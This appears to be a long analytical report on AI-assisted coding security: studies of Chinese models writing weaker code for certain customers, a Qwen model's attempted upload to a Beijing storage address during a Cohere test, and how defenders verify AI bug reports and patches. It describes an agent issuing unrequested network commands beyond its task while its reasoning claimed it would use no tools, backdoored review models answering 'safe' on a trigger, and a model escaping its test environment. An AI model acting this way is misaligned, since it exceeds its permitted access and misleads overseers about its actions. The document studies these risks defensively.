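Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural, since a government employee would be unlikely to tell the model who they work for. Lennart Heim, formerly of RAND, found the study credible but thought the difference was probably small in practice. He noted that coding agents increasingly read whole codebases, where a licence notice at the top of a file may name the company or agency. A user could then reveal the customer's identity to the model without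 meaning to.

### Attacks on running apps

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo, a company that alters AI models, had a 30-billion-weight version of Qwen3-Coder build the same web service thousands of times. Users of the service could sign up, log in and store a private secret. Hirundo removed much of the guesswork from the scoring by attacking each running app with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. It counted an app as hackable if at least one attack worked.

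The model built 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. It built another 380 for neutral prompts, which named either nobody or a local football fan club. Apps for the US contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for the Chinese contractor. Apps for the Hong Kong group were 28% more likely to let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets.

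Those percentages are relative. *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (Uren, 2026) gives the underlying rates for the two contractors as 70% and 59%. Uren points out that a model whose code fails more than half the time even at best needs other checks for every customer.

A working exploit is much better evidence of a flaw than an AI judge's opinion, but relying on exploits limited the test to one kind of app and a fixed set of attacks. Hirundo also included apps that ran but might have failed BaxBench's full functional check, because a model of this size produces few that pass. A customer might therefore have rejected some of the apps in the results for reasons other than security.

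If the customer made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 59% and 70% would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time with 190 apps on each side, which meets the usual 5% standard. But four kinds of customer can be paired in six ways, and two measures of security make 12 possible comparisons, not counting the tests with an added security instruction. The 2.5% figure is valid if Hirundo chose this comparison in advance, but the evidence is much weaker if it looked at all 12 and reported the most striking one.

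Adding a general instruction to write secure code did not help. With that instruction, the US contractor's apps were 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's, although this comparison used only 70 apps for each prompt.

Hirundo then altered the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and repeated the tests. All three gaps disappeared. On ten other coding tasks, the altered model built working apps as often as the original.

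Luria presents this as the first proof that the weakness is in the weights. But Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only the customer, so any real difference had to come from how the weights responded to that change, whether or not the repair worked. CrowdStrike had also tested raw weights. The repair is more interesting as evidence that political training caused the gap, but that evidence is weak. Even if the gap between the two contractors fell from 11 points to zero, a change that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. Three gaps disappearing is better evidence than one, though the comparisons share some apps.

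The improvement may have another cause, because any substantial change to a model's weights can alter how it writes code. Hirundo could test this by removing an unrelated set of opinions from a second copy of the model, with a similar amount of training, and checking whether the gaps remained. Hirundo offers the altered model for download and sells the method. Luria describes the two earlier studies as "early evidence of backdoors", which is a stronger claim than either CrowdStrike or Booz Allen made.

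### How many answers a tester needs

Defenders who want to run such a test need enough answers to tell a real difference from luck. For two rates p₁ and p₂, a standard formula for the number of answers per customer is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the customer makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). For CrowdStrike's two rates, 0.19 and 0.272, the terms in square brackets add up to 0.352 and the squared difference is 0.0067, which gives about 410 answers for each customer.

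| Rates compared | Answers needed per customer | Answers the study had |
|---|---|---|
| 19% and 27.2% (CrowdStrike, no customer and Tibetan control system) | about 410 | 250 |
| 22.8% and 27.2% (CrowdStrike, control systems in general and in Tibet) | about 1,520 | 250 at most for Tibet |
| 59% and 70% (Hirundo, Chinese and US contractors) | about 290 | 190 |

With 250 answers, CrowdStrike had about a 59% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one it reported. This estimate also assumes that the answers are independent, but they came from 50 tasks repeated five times each, and answers to the same task tend to be similar. Comparing the same task with and without the customer's name partly makes up for this.

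Alder Hospital's programmers would need 410 programs written with the hospital's name in the prompt and 410 without it. But the trigger might be the town, the name of a supplier or the type of patient record. If they tried 20 phrases, they would need 410 programs for each phrase and 410 with none of them, or 8,610 in all. Somebody would then have to check every program for vulnerabilities.

Testing many phrases also produces false alarms. CrowdStrike compared 120 phrases with its neutral instruction. If none of them had any effect, about six would appear significant at the 5% level. To keep the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, a tester could divide the 5% by 120 and use the result as the threshold for each comparison. Each phrase and the neutral instruction would then need about 1,000 answers, or about 121,000 in all.

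A backdoor that always works is far easier to find than one that works occasionally. If a model's code is flawed 19% of the time for most customers and every time for one, testers can usually find the backdoor with ten answers per customer. They need hundreds of answers only if the backdoor works occasionally, but an attacker who expects such tests has good reason to build the occasional kind.

### Replications, official tests and replies

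No organisation with nothing to sell appears to have published a repeat of any of the three tests. The nearest academic study, *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026), used different models and customers. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B descriptions of 18 kinds of programmer, varying in nationality, gender and experience. Across more than 35,000 programs, they found no consistent pattern of security flaws for any kind of user.

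The descriptions did change how often the programs worked. Gemini's score fell by an average of 1.54 percentage points, while GPT-OSS's rose by 3.4% to 5.7%. Irrelevant details about a user can therefore affect code quality even when nobody suspects a political motive. The security result is less informative because the tasks were programming puzzles, and solving them gives a model fewer chances to mishandle passwords or databases than writing a web service does.

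US government evaluators have examined some of the same developers' models, but their published findings don't show whether the models write worse code for particular customers. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. A defender could use that result when deciding which model should read untrusted files. NIST also found that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the US models did. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes an evaluation that found the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best US models.

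The four Chinese developers did not respond when Fox News asked them about Booz Allen's findings. They also publish little that outsiders could check. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested the other models privately.

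### Sabotage, side effect or chance

Chance could explain some of the individual results, but it is a less convincing explanation for all three studies, which used different scoring methods and found differences in a similar direction. The significant phrases that CrowdStrike named were also about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, whereas chance results might just as easily have involved a shop or a car maker. The case against chance is weaker, however, because six of CrowdStrike's eight geopolitical phrases concerned subjects sensitive to Beijing, so false positives would often have involved one of those subjects, and because a company that tests a model and finds nothing has less reason to publish.

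Researchers could fairly easily test whether the difference between customers arose by chance. They would choose one model, one customer and one scoring method in advance, then collect about a thousand new answers for that customer and the same number for a neutral one. They would need to look for a cause only if the difference remained.

If the effect remained, sabotage would be one explanation. Heim considered it implausible that the developers had chosen these triggers on purpose. An attacker would also struggle to exploit an increase of eight percentage points in ordinary flaws, because they would not know which programs had the extra flaws or where. By contrast, the backdoors in AISLE's Linux demonstration were cheap to make and worked every time. However, the spies in Banerjee and Aarne's story kept their flaws rare to avoid detection, so a weak effect does not rule out sabotage.

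CrowdStrike thinks a side effect of political training is more likely. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained its model to comply. The model could have learned to associate Falun Gong or Uyghurs with bad things in general, and then written worse code when a prompt mentioned them. CrowdStrike suggests this may be emergent misalignment. Lawfare explains that this happens when training a model on one narrow subject makes its answers worse on many others.

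The earlier CrowdStrike figures give some support to this. The highest flaw rate in the Washington Post report, 42.1%, was for control systems run by the Islamic State, a group that Western models also refuse to help. A model that had learned to treat certain names as bad would react to a terrorist group as well as to Beijing's opponents. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* reports that DeepSeek's most secure code was for the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to sabotage American software.

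Booz Allen's results are less consistent with the idea that political training degrades code. One might expect the models that refused the most political tasks to show the largest effect, but MiniMax refused 80% of them and its score rose by 20%, while Qwen refused 54% and its score rose by 130%. Four models are too few to establish a pattern either way.

When told that the customer was a US agency, some models wrote 70 to 150 lines of reasoning about Chinese policy before starting on the program. Booz Allen's researchers suggest that this may have distracted the models. But the three Chinese models whose reasoning the researchers could read had the smaller increases, of 0%, 5% and 20%. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the models an equally long but harmless distraction.

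Uneven training data could have a similar effect without any political training. For example, public code connected with Tibet might come from less experienced programmers, and a model might imitate it. If so, Western models trained on much of the same public code should show the same weakness.

To test the political explanation directly, researchers could give one copy of a model political training, give another copy the same amount of unrelated training, and compare the code they write for each customer. They could also use a finished model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a feature in the internal activity of both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that affects how closely their answers follow Chinese government positions. Researchers could turn this feature down and check whether the code for Tibet improves more than the code for a football club.

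Neither experiment would rule out a deliberate backdoor, because someone could have planted one that relies on the same feature. A broad trigger would not rule one out either, since the model that Hughes and colleagues trained to respond to Joe Biden also responded to other politicians. The kinds of flaw would be stronger evidence than the number of flaws. If the extra flaws kept taking one unusual form that an attacker could find from outside and exploit, sabotage would become much more likely. Evidence of who intended it would have to come from training data, internal messages or people who worked on the model.

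A difference in averages also doesn't show which programs were affected. Suppose CrowdStrike's figures are exactly right and mentioning Tibet caused the whole increase. About 27 of every 100 programs for Tibetan control systems would be vulnerable, and 19 of those would probably have been vulnerable for any customer. No one could tell by looking at the 27 programs which eight were vulnerable because of the mention of Tibet.

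## A Qwen model's attempted upload during a security task

In October 2026, a Chinese model tried to send a test file to a storage address in Beijing during a task for Cohere, the Canadian AI company. Cohere had asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The attempted upload was much easier to recognise than slightly weaker code written for certain customers would be.

Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* on 26 October to warn organisations that run such models on their own servers. Many of them assume that their data can't leave their premises if they hold the weights. The model was Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which had been on Hugging Face for two months. Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, puts its downloads there at more than three million.

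### What the model did

The task came from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives AI agents the work of a security analyst. It required a rule to detect when somebody uses curl, a common file-transfer tool, to download a script and then runs it.

The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had and read the network settings. Next, it ran a command to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model also checked whether the upload had worked. The upload had failed because Cohere's sandbox had no connection to the internet.

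Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, points out that the test string was fixed and contained nothing the model had just learned about the machine. A successful upload would therefore have revealed very little, perhaps only that a machine at a certain internet address was running the command. The same command would have caused a leak if it had uploaded a real file instead of the test string.

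Cohere gave the model the same prompt again and got a normal detection rule. Across its tests, Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000.

The clean second run counts against a backdoor that fires every time on this prompt, as Mada's Linux kernel backdoors did on kernel code, but it is weaker evidence against one that fires only sometimes. If the prompt triggered the upload half the time, one repeat would still have come out clean half the time.

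### A leftover from training or a backdoor

Cohere said it could not determine whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Models learn to use tools by practising in simulated computer environments. If Alibaba ran those environments on its own cloud service, the practice may have included many uploads to Alibaba addresses, and the model might occasionally repeat one when there is no reason to.

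Most outside researchers whose views appeared in the press thought something like this was more likely than espionage. Adam Karvonen of the research group Truthful AI wrote on X that he guessed the upload attempt was a "training artifact" and that Cohere had overblown it. Ivan Zhang, a Cohere co-founder, was also cautious about motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, he said Cohere's own models had picked up strange habits in training simulators.

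Some security engineers offered another innocent explanation. People who write detection rules often run a harmless version of an attack to see what it leaves in the logs, and the model may have been doing the same. But Franzen notes that the rule was supposed to catch a download followed by execution, whereas the model attempted an upload. The explanation also doesn't account for the statement about using no tools.

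That statement is the most suspicious detail, because a model hiding its actions might well write it. But Cornelißen cites The Register, a technology news site, which found that the same reasoning referred to an earlier conversation that never took place. A confused model could make both errors, and a model carefully planning to deceive would have little reason to invent the conversation.

The address is weak evidence too. Alibaba Cloud, like Amazon, rents storage to the public, so an address there doesn't show that Alibaba controlled it. When Franzen's publication, VentureBeat, checked the address after Cohere's announcement, the service reported no such storage container. Cohere has not established who, if anyone, controlled the address at the time of the test. If nobody did, it would be a poor place to collect stolen data, but it would still put users at risk, because a stranger might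 register the unused name and receive whatever models send there.

Cornelißen reports that Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October. The company was also not immediately available to comment for Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026).

Cohere competes with Alibaba and sells its models to businesses and governments as a "sovereign" alternative. In its post, Cohere promotes those models and calls on governments to say whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models running on government computers. The test came from a new security business that Cohere was setting up as part of its planned purchase of AISLE, the company where Mada built his backdoors. So two of the public warnings about altered or misbehaving open-weight models come from companies that are about to merge.

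To its credit, Cohere responded to developers' requests for more evidence by releasing a record of the model's session and a script for reproducing the behaviour, which gave outsiders something to check. Bot Mutiny reports that one initial sceptic who went through this material found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intent. Cohere has not published the same test on its own models or any other company's, so nobody can say whether Qwen does this more often than competing models.

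### Check Point's 64 replays

In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point used the released record to examine the upload's destination. It replayed the moment of the upload 64 times, each time giving the model the recorded session up to just before the address in the command and letting the model write the rest.

*The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the 64 replays produced 52 different host names (the part of a web address that identifies a server). Some looked like addresses on a local network, and others weren't valid addresses. Even the most common name can have appeared in at most 13 replays, or 20% of them. A backdoor built to deliver data to one server should have produced the same address nearly every time.

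This makes it unlikely that the model has a fixed destination that the recorded session was enough to reveal. It is weaker evidence about which company's servers the model favours, because cloud services often put the storage container's name in the host name, so two containers at the same company would count as different hosts. However, two days before Check Point's post, Cornelißen had described 64 generated addresses that included hosts at Amazon and Microsoft as well as Alibaba.

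The replays can't show how often the model starts an upload that nobody asked for, because every replay began after the model had already started one. Wes stresses this, and Check Point acknowledges it. When Check Point started a little earlier in the session, just swapping the order of two download tools in a check changed how often the model went on to write a network command with curl. A rate measured from one starting text may therefore be quite different from the rate in ordinary use.

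Cohere's own follow-up tests have the same limitation. Its researchers wrote the beginning of a network command and had the model finish it hundreds of times. At one step, supplying another piece of the command raised the share of answers containing a web address from 4% to 92%. Critics told TechCrunch that this steered the model towards the behaviour. Cohere replied that the original attempt happened without such help. That is true, but it doesn't support the percentages from the follow-up tests.

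### Testing for something this rare

Suppose a model attempts an upload in exactly one call in 100,000, and each call is independent of the others. The chance of seeing at least one attempt in n calls is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p = 1/100,000.

To make that chance 95%, a tester needs about 3/p calls, or 300,000.

| Calls | Average number of upload attempts | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
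| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | almost 100% |

Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million agent turns a week could see up to 100 such upload attempts, or one in every 100,000 turns. At that rate, a test the size of CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1, which used about 30,000 prompts, would probably have missed the behaviour. The service would reach 300,000 turns in about five hours, so its users would very likely encounter the behaviour on the first day, even if the developer had tested the model fairly thoroughly.

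Both numbers depend on a rate that nobody knows well. Cohere's figure is an upper limit, and a rarer behaviour would need more than 300,000 calls. If the figure comes from a single upload, the true rate could plausibly be between a fortieth of the observed rate and more than five times that rate. The estimate of 100 a week also assumes the service's work resembles Cohere's tests. A company whose agents mostly summarise documents might see far fewer attempts than one whose agents run commands all day.

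Defenders can reverse the calculation to interpret a clean test. If they make n calls and see no incidents, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. If Alder Hospital's programmers ran 3,000 tasks without an incident, they could rule out rates above roughly one in 1,000. Cohere's rate, which is a hundred times lower, would still be possible.

Upload attempts are at least easy to count, because software can record every connection a model tries to make, so nobody has to read 300,000 answers. But the calculation assumes that every call has the same small chance of an upload attempt, which is wrong for a backdoor. If the tests don't include the trigger, 300,000 calls are no more likely to reveal the backdoor than 300.

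### Why the upload failed

Cohere's sandbox had no internet connection, so the upload failed. Cohere wrote that "the request died at the container wall". The sandbox would have blocked the request whether it came from a backdoor, a habit learned in training or a reasonable attempt to test a rule. Cohere could therefore keep the data from reaching Beijing without ever determining the cause.

Cohere did not have to guess anything about Qwen, whereas defenders who use scanners or customer tests must guess roughly what to look for.

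A monitor that read only the model's reasoning would have missed the upload attempt, because the reasoning included a promise to use no tools. Cohere concludes that "a reasoning trace is not a security boundary", and Cornelißen recommends that defenders check the commands a model issues and record the blocked ones. Cohere learned of the attempt only because it could see what the sandbox had blocked.

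For most organisations, the main advice is to limit the model's permissions. A model that can only chat and cannot run commands cannot upload anything by itself, even on a connected computer. For models that can run commands, Cornelißen suggests blocking all outgoing traffic by default and allowing only the destinations a task needs, such as the site that supplies software packages. An allowed site that accepts files from anybody could still receive stolen ones. Wes suggests taking one task that should work offline, checking what the agent is allowed to reach, removing any access the task does not need and confirming that the agent can still do the job. He would also withhold broad authority from this model until somebody has investigated further, although he does not think the evidence proves a backdoor.

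The hospital's programmers could follow this advice fairly easily. To write a detection rule, a model needs sample logs and a description of the attack, but not patient records, working passwords or internet access. Without these in the sandbox, the model could not complete an upload and would have no valuable data to send.

This kind of isolation works for a model the defenders run themselves. With a hosted model, they can still sandbox the tools, but if the operator is the adversary, it already receives everything in the prompt.

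The sandbox is also a trusted component, meaning that the protection fails if the sandbox does. Sandboxes are software with vulnerabilities, and people sometimes set them up wrongly. The OpenAI model that got into Hugging Face had first broken out of its test environment. The stronger the model, the less a defender should rely on software alone to contain it. A separate computer with no network connection is a cruder barrier, but it leaves the model far fewer mistakes to exploit, and defenders can see whether a cable is plugged in.

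### What leaves the sandbox with the work

Even a perfect sandbox can't contain harm in a model's output, because the defenders use that output outside it. Suppose Alder Hospital's backdoored model writes the password-reset page on an offline computer. It makes no suspicious connection and reads no file it shouldn't. The programmers then copy the page to the real website, including the links that never expire, which leaves patients exposed even though isolation protected the computer the model worked on.

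An upload command can also leave the sandbox as part of the finished code. Qwen ran its command during the task, when Cohere could stop it. If a model wrote a similar command into the hospital's code, it would run later on the hospital's own server, with the server's access to patient records and the internet. The programmers could first run the code in a second sandbox and watch for connections. They would catch an immediate upload, but could miss one that starts only when a real patient logs in.

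A bad detection rule is even harder to catch this way, because it does harm by failing to raise an alert. For example, a rule might detect a malicious script saved in the temporary folder but miss the same script saved elsewhere. Such a rule makes no network connection and changes no file, so it will pass any sandbox test, and during an attack the hospital's screens will look normal.

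## Which AI bug reports can be checked

Defenders can check some kinds of AI output without knowing anything about the model that produced it. For example, if a tool reports a bug and supplies a file that should make the program crash, they can open the file in that program on a machine they trust and see what happens. They can't check a report that the program has no bugs this way, because it comes with no file to test.

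The AI Cyber Challenge, a very large public test of AI systems that find and repair bugs, relied on files like these. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching and repairing open-source programs without human help. The programs included the file-transfer tool curl and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them new but modelled on old, real ones, so a model could not simply recall the answer from its training data.

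### How a failing input proves a bug

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes four things that a system could submit. The organisers set the points based on how much developer time a right answer would save or a wrong one would waste.

| Submission | What it contained | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Failing input | Data that makes the program misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A change that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
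| Verdict | A judgement on whether a code scanner's bug report is right | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | Several submissions linked to the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The organisers tested failing inputs with a harness, a small program that feeds data to one part of a larger program. They also built the software with sanitizers, which add checks that stop a program when it does something forbidden. For example, a picture library might set aside memory for 100 pixels because the file's header gives that number, when the file contains 200. Without a sanitizer, the library may write the extra pixels over other data and keep running. The sanitizer stops it at the first extra pixel and reports the line of code responsible.

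Running a program on an input file gives the same result whoever made the file. One team had AI write more than 90% of its system's code, but the organisers did not have to review that code before accepting an input that made a program fail, because they ran the program on that input themselves. Defenders could do the same with a file from a model they believe has a backdoor.

Defenders should accept only the input file that triggers the bug from the AI tool. If the tool also supplies the harness or its own copy of the program, the bug may exist only in what it supplied. The file could also be a working attack, so defenders should run it in a sandbox. This check depends on trusting the machine, the compiler and the sanitizer.

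A failed attempt to reproduce a bug proves much less than a successful one. In one competition, a flaw planted in systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, caused a crash only the second time the program ran. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some teams' systems ran their input only once, got no crash and threw away a correct answer.

Many flaws never cause a crash. The 63 planted flaws covered 34 types, including some that let an attacker run commands or reach files outside a permitted folder. Sanitizers can detect some of these because the forbidden action is much the same in every program. But no general tool includes Alder Hospital's rule that password-reset links should expire after an hour. The programmers would have to turn that rule into a test, which could request a link, move the server's clock forward two hours and try to use the link. Anyone could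 then confirm the flaw by running the test.

### What the systems found and repaired

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the official results, including flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues later counted more of these flaws.

| Flaws | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Planted (63 in total) | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real, DARPA's count | 18 | 11 |
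| Real, later count by Zhang and colleagues | 25 | 12 |

DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, so older accounts have lower percentages. Its page describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the teams identified, but 43 is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, all 11 patches for real flaws were for Java programs, and three of the patches came without a failing input.

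The totals include every flaw that at least one of the seven systems found, so a defender with a single tool will probably find fewer. Many of the flaws were fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues ran a fuzzer, a program that tries huge numbers of altered inputs, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws without using a language model. Many of the study's authors were on the winning team, but this result makes the competition look less impressive.

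The organisers had a list of the planted flaws, so they know the teams missed nine. Nobody knows what share of the real flaws the teams found, because no complete list of those exists.

### Thousands of reports in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI was finding possible bugs far faster than people could check them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses Claude models to search widely used software for flaws, partly by having other companies search their own code. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October.

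On its dashboard for open-source software, which presumably leaves out most of what the partner companies found, Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November:

- 37,966 possible flaws found
- 6,376 reviewed by outside security firms, which confirmed 6,009 (94.2%)
- 5,087 reported to the people who maintain the software
- 629 patched

In the review described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic or an outside firm first reproduces the problem, then reassesses how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainers. Some maintainers ask for reports without this review, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone out that way by November. Other maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

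The 94.2% applies only to the one-sixth of possible flaws that somebody reviewed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions how that figure accounts for about 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. It also reports that curl's maintainers judged 19 of 34 published reports not to be vulnerabilities. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, but curl's maintainers made that judgement themselves.

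A report can be accurate about a bug but wrong about its importance. A crash shows that a program fails on a certain input, but an attacker may have no way to deliver that input or nothing to gain from the failure. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's and the maintainers' severity ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

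A compromised tool could exploit this by reporting hundreds of real but minor bugs as urgent. The defenders could confirm every one and still run out of time to look at the code that mattered. They can limit the damage by deciding in advance which parts of the software to examine first, and by rating the severity of each bug themselves.

None of Glasswing's figures measures how many flaws Claude missed. The 94.2% is the share of reviewed reports that were correct, so a tool that reported one real bug and left out a thousand others would score 100%.

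### Why a report of no bugs is hard to check

A tool can prove that a program has a bug by producing one input that makes it fail. A short report that the code looks safe does not prove that there are no bugs, because that would require accounting for every possible input. An adversary therefore gains little by making a model invent bugs, since defenders can test them, and much more by making it leave out a real one.

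The competition's organisers sent out 13 bug reports from code scanners, eight correct and five wrong, and scored each team's verdicts on them. Three teams relied mainly on failing inputs. Their systems accepted a report if they had an input that caused a crash at the place it named, but they had no similar evidence for rejecting a report. Two other teams had language models judge the reports directly, and their systems got 10 and 9 of the 13 right, compared with 8 for a system that accepted every report.

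In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) got vulnerability-checking models to answer "safe" whenever a trigger was present, even if the code was flawed.

Testers can look for this behaviour by giving a model code with known flaws and changing only the description of the user. Booz Allen ran such an audit in the study that compared four Chinese models with Claude. It built a Python application of about 700 lines in 13 files and planted ten flaws in it. Each model had to list the flaws it found, with the file, severity and a recommended fix for each. Because Booz Allen knew all ten flaws, it could count the ones each model left out.

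One description presented the user as an engineer at a US defence contractor whose code had to pass rigorous security review. A model might search harder after reading that, regardless of any bias for or against the United States. Booz Allen therefore added a plainer description, which said only that the assistant reviewed code for a US federal agency.

Booz Allen has not published how many of the ten flaws each model found for each user, so the audit offers a useful design but no evidence that any model held back. Ten flaws is also a small sample. If a model found nine for one user and six for another, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about three times in ten.

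Booz Allen reports that MiniMax consistently refused to audit code for a US weapons system. A refusal is inconvenient but much safer than a false clean report, because the user knows the code still needs checking.

### Estimating what a tool misses

Defenders can plant flaws in their own software for the same purpose. If they plant 20 in a copy of the code and the tool finds 18, it seems to miss about 10%. They can then estimate how many real flaws remain. If the tool also reported 45 real flaws, and those were 90% of the total, then

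estimated total = 45 ÷ (18/20) = 50,

so about five would still be in the code.

With only 20 planted flaws, the estimate is rough. A tool that finds 18 could plausibly miss anywhere from 1% to 32% of such flaws in the long run (a 95% confidence interval). If it found 90 of 100, the range would narrow to about 5% to 18%, but somebody would have to write 100 believable flaws and keep them all off the real website.

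Planting more flaws does not help if they differ from the real ones. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the fuzzer found 30 of 40 planted flaws in C programs, but only 4 of 23 in Java programs. Someone who had measured it on the C programs would have expected it to miss a quarter of the Java flaws, but it missed more than four-fifths. Fuzzers do worse with Java inputs that must follow strict formats and with flaws that make a program hang.

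An adversary can create the same kind of gap deliberately. Suppose Alder Hospital's code contains 50 ordinary flaws and three that an adversary inserted, and the adversary has trained the tool to ignore those three. The tool finds 18 of the 20 flaws that the programmers planted as a test and 45 of the 50 ordinary ones, so the programmers estimate that five flaws remain. The true number is eight. The estimate is not far off, but the adversary knows where three of the eight are and would use those in an attack.

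The programmers can make the test harder to evade by planting flaws that an adversary would want, such as a reset link that never expires. They can put the same flaws in two copies of the code and change the hospital's name and the file names in one of them. If the tool found 18 of the 20 flaws in the renamed copy and only 9 in the original, a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in 100.

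If the tool finds 18 of the 20 planted flaws in both copies, the programmers have learned that it can find those 18 in that code. It may still ignore other kinds of flaw. Defenders can plant only the kinds they have thought of, and an adversary who knows the usual lists of flaws can choose a different kind for the tool to ignore.

### What tests can show about a patch

A patch is easier to check than a report that finds no bugs, but harder to check than a failing input. Defenders can run the failing input again to confirm that the program no longer fails. They then need to check whether the patch broke anything else or added a new flaw.

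In the competition's semifinal, a team could get credit for a patch only if it had found the flaw itself. In the final, the organisers instead tested each patch against the failing inputs from all seven teams. This is a better test of an untrusted tool, because a tool that writes both the failing input and the patch could produce a patch that blocks that one input and leaves the flaw open to others. The patched program also had to build and pass tests of its normal functions. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that the organisers still checked the patches by hand after the competition.

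The automatic checks alone would have let many bad patches through. Zhang and colleagues gave two coding agents the failing inputs and crash reports for all 63 planted flaws. Claude Code produced patches for 53 flaws that passed every automatic check, but human experts judged 20 of them (38%) to be wrong. A simpler agent produced passing patches for 57 flaws, and the experts judged 26 of them (46%) to be wrong.

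Some of these patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for example by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of iterations. One made an image library draw the wrong colours along edges. Another fixed a memory error but made part of the program's encoding code unreachable, and a third caused a memory leak. The program's own tests missed all of these problems.

The agents used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better on the same flaws, but patching was still difficult in 2026. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) found that only 26% of AI-written patches fixed the flaw without weakening security elsewhere or making a wrong change. The test was deliberately hard. It used new, complex flaws and gave the models some false information.

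As far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with the agents in either study. A backdoored model can fix the reported bug correctly and still add something else, as the models in the AISLE demonstration did.

Functional tests are poor at catching behavior that a patch adds, because they cover only what the tester expected the program to do. For example, a tester may check that a password reset link works, that it sets a new password and that a misspelled link fails. A patch could pass all three tests and also make the program accept one secret password for every account.

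Defenders can see exactly which lines a patch changes, so they have much less to read than if they had to search the whole program. DARPA reports that four teams produced patches of a single line, while one patch that scored was more than 300 lines long. A programmer can read a one-line patch that checks a length before copying data and be fairly sure it does nothing else. A 300-line patch from an untrusted model has many more places to hide something, so defenders could reject it and ask for a smaller one, or split it into parts to test separately.

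Defenders could also use only the tool's failing input and write the patch themselves. The untrusted model would then help them find a flaw without adding any code to their software. This takes more of people's time, which is already scarce. In May 2026, Anthropic said that the serious bugs found by Claude Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Defenders with hundreds of confirmed bugs might reasonably write their own patches for login pages and encryption, and accept short AI-written patches elsewhere after reading them.

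Two teams in the competition also briefly ran a fuzzer on the patched program. This can reveal that a patch closed only one path to a bug or that it causes new crashes. Judges accepted every patch from one of those teams, though Zhang and colleagues think its strict filtering and the particular flaws it patched probably explain much of that. A fuzzer would not detect the secret password, because accepting a password does not cause a crash.

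### Testing detection rules

Defenders can replay a recorded attack in a sandbox and see whether a detection rule raises an alert. They can also run the rule on a month of ordinary logs and count the false alarms. Neither test shows whether the rule would detect a version of the attack that nobody has recorded.

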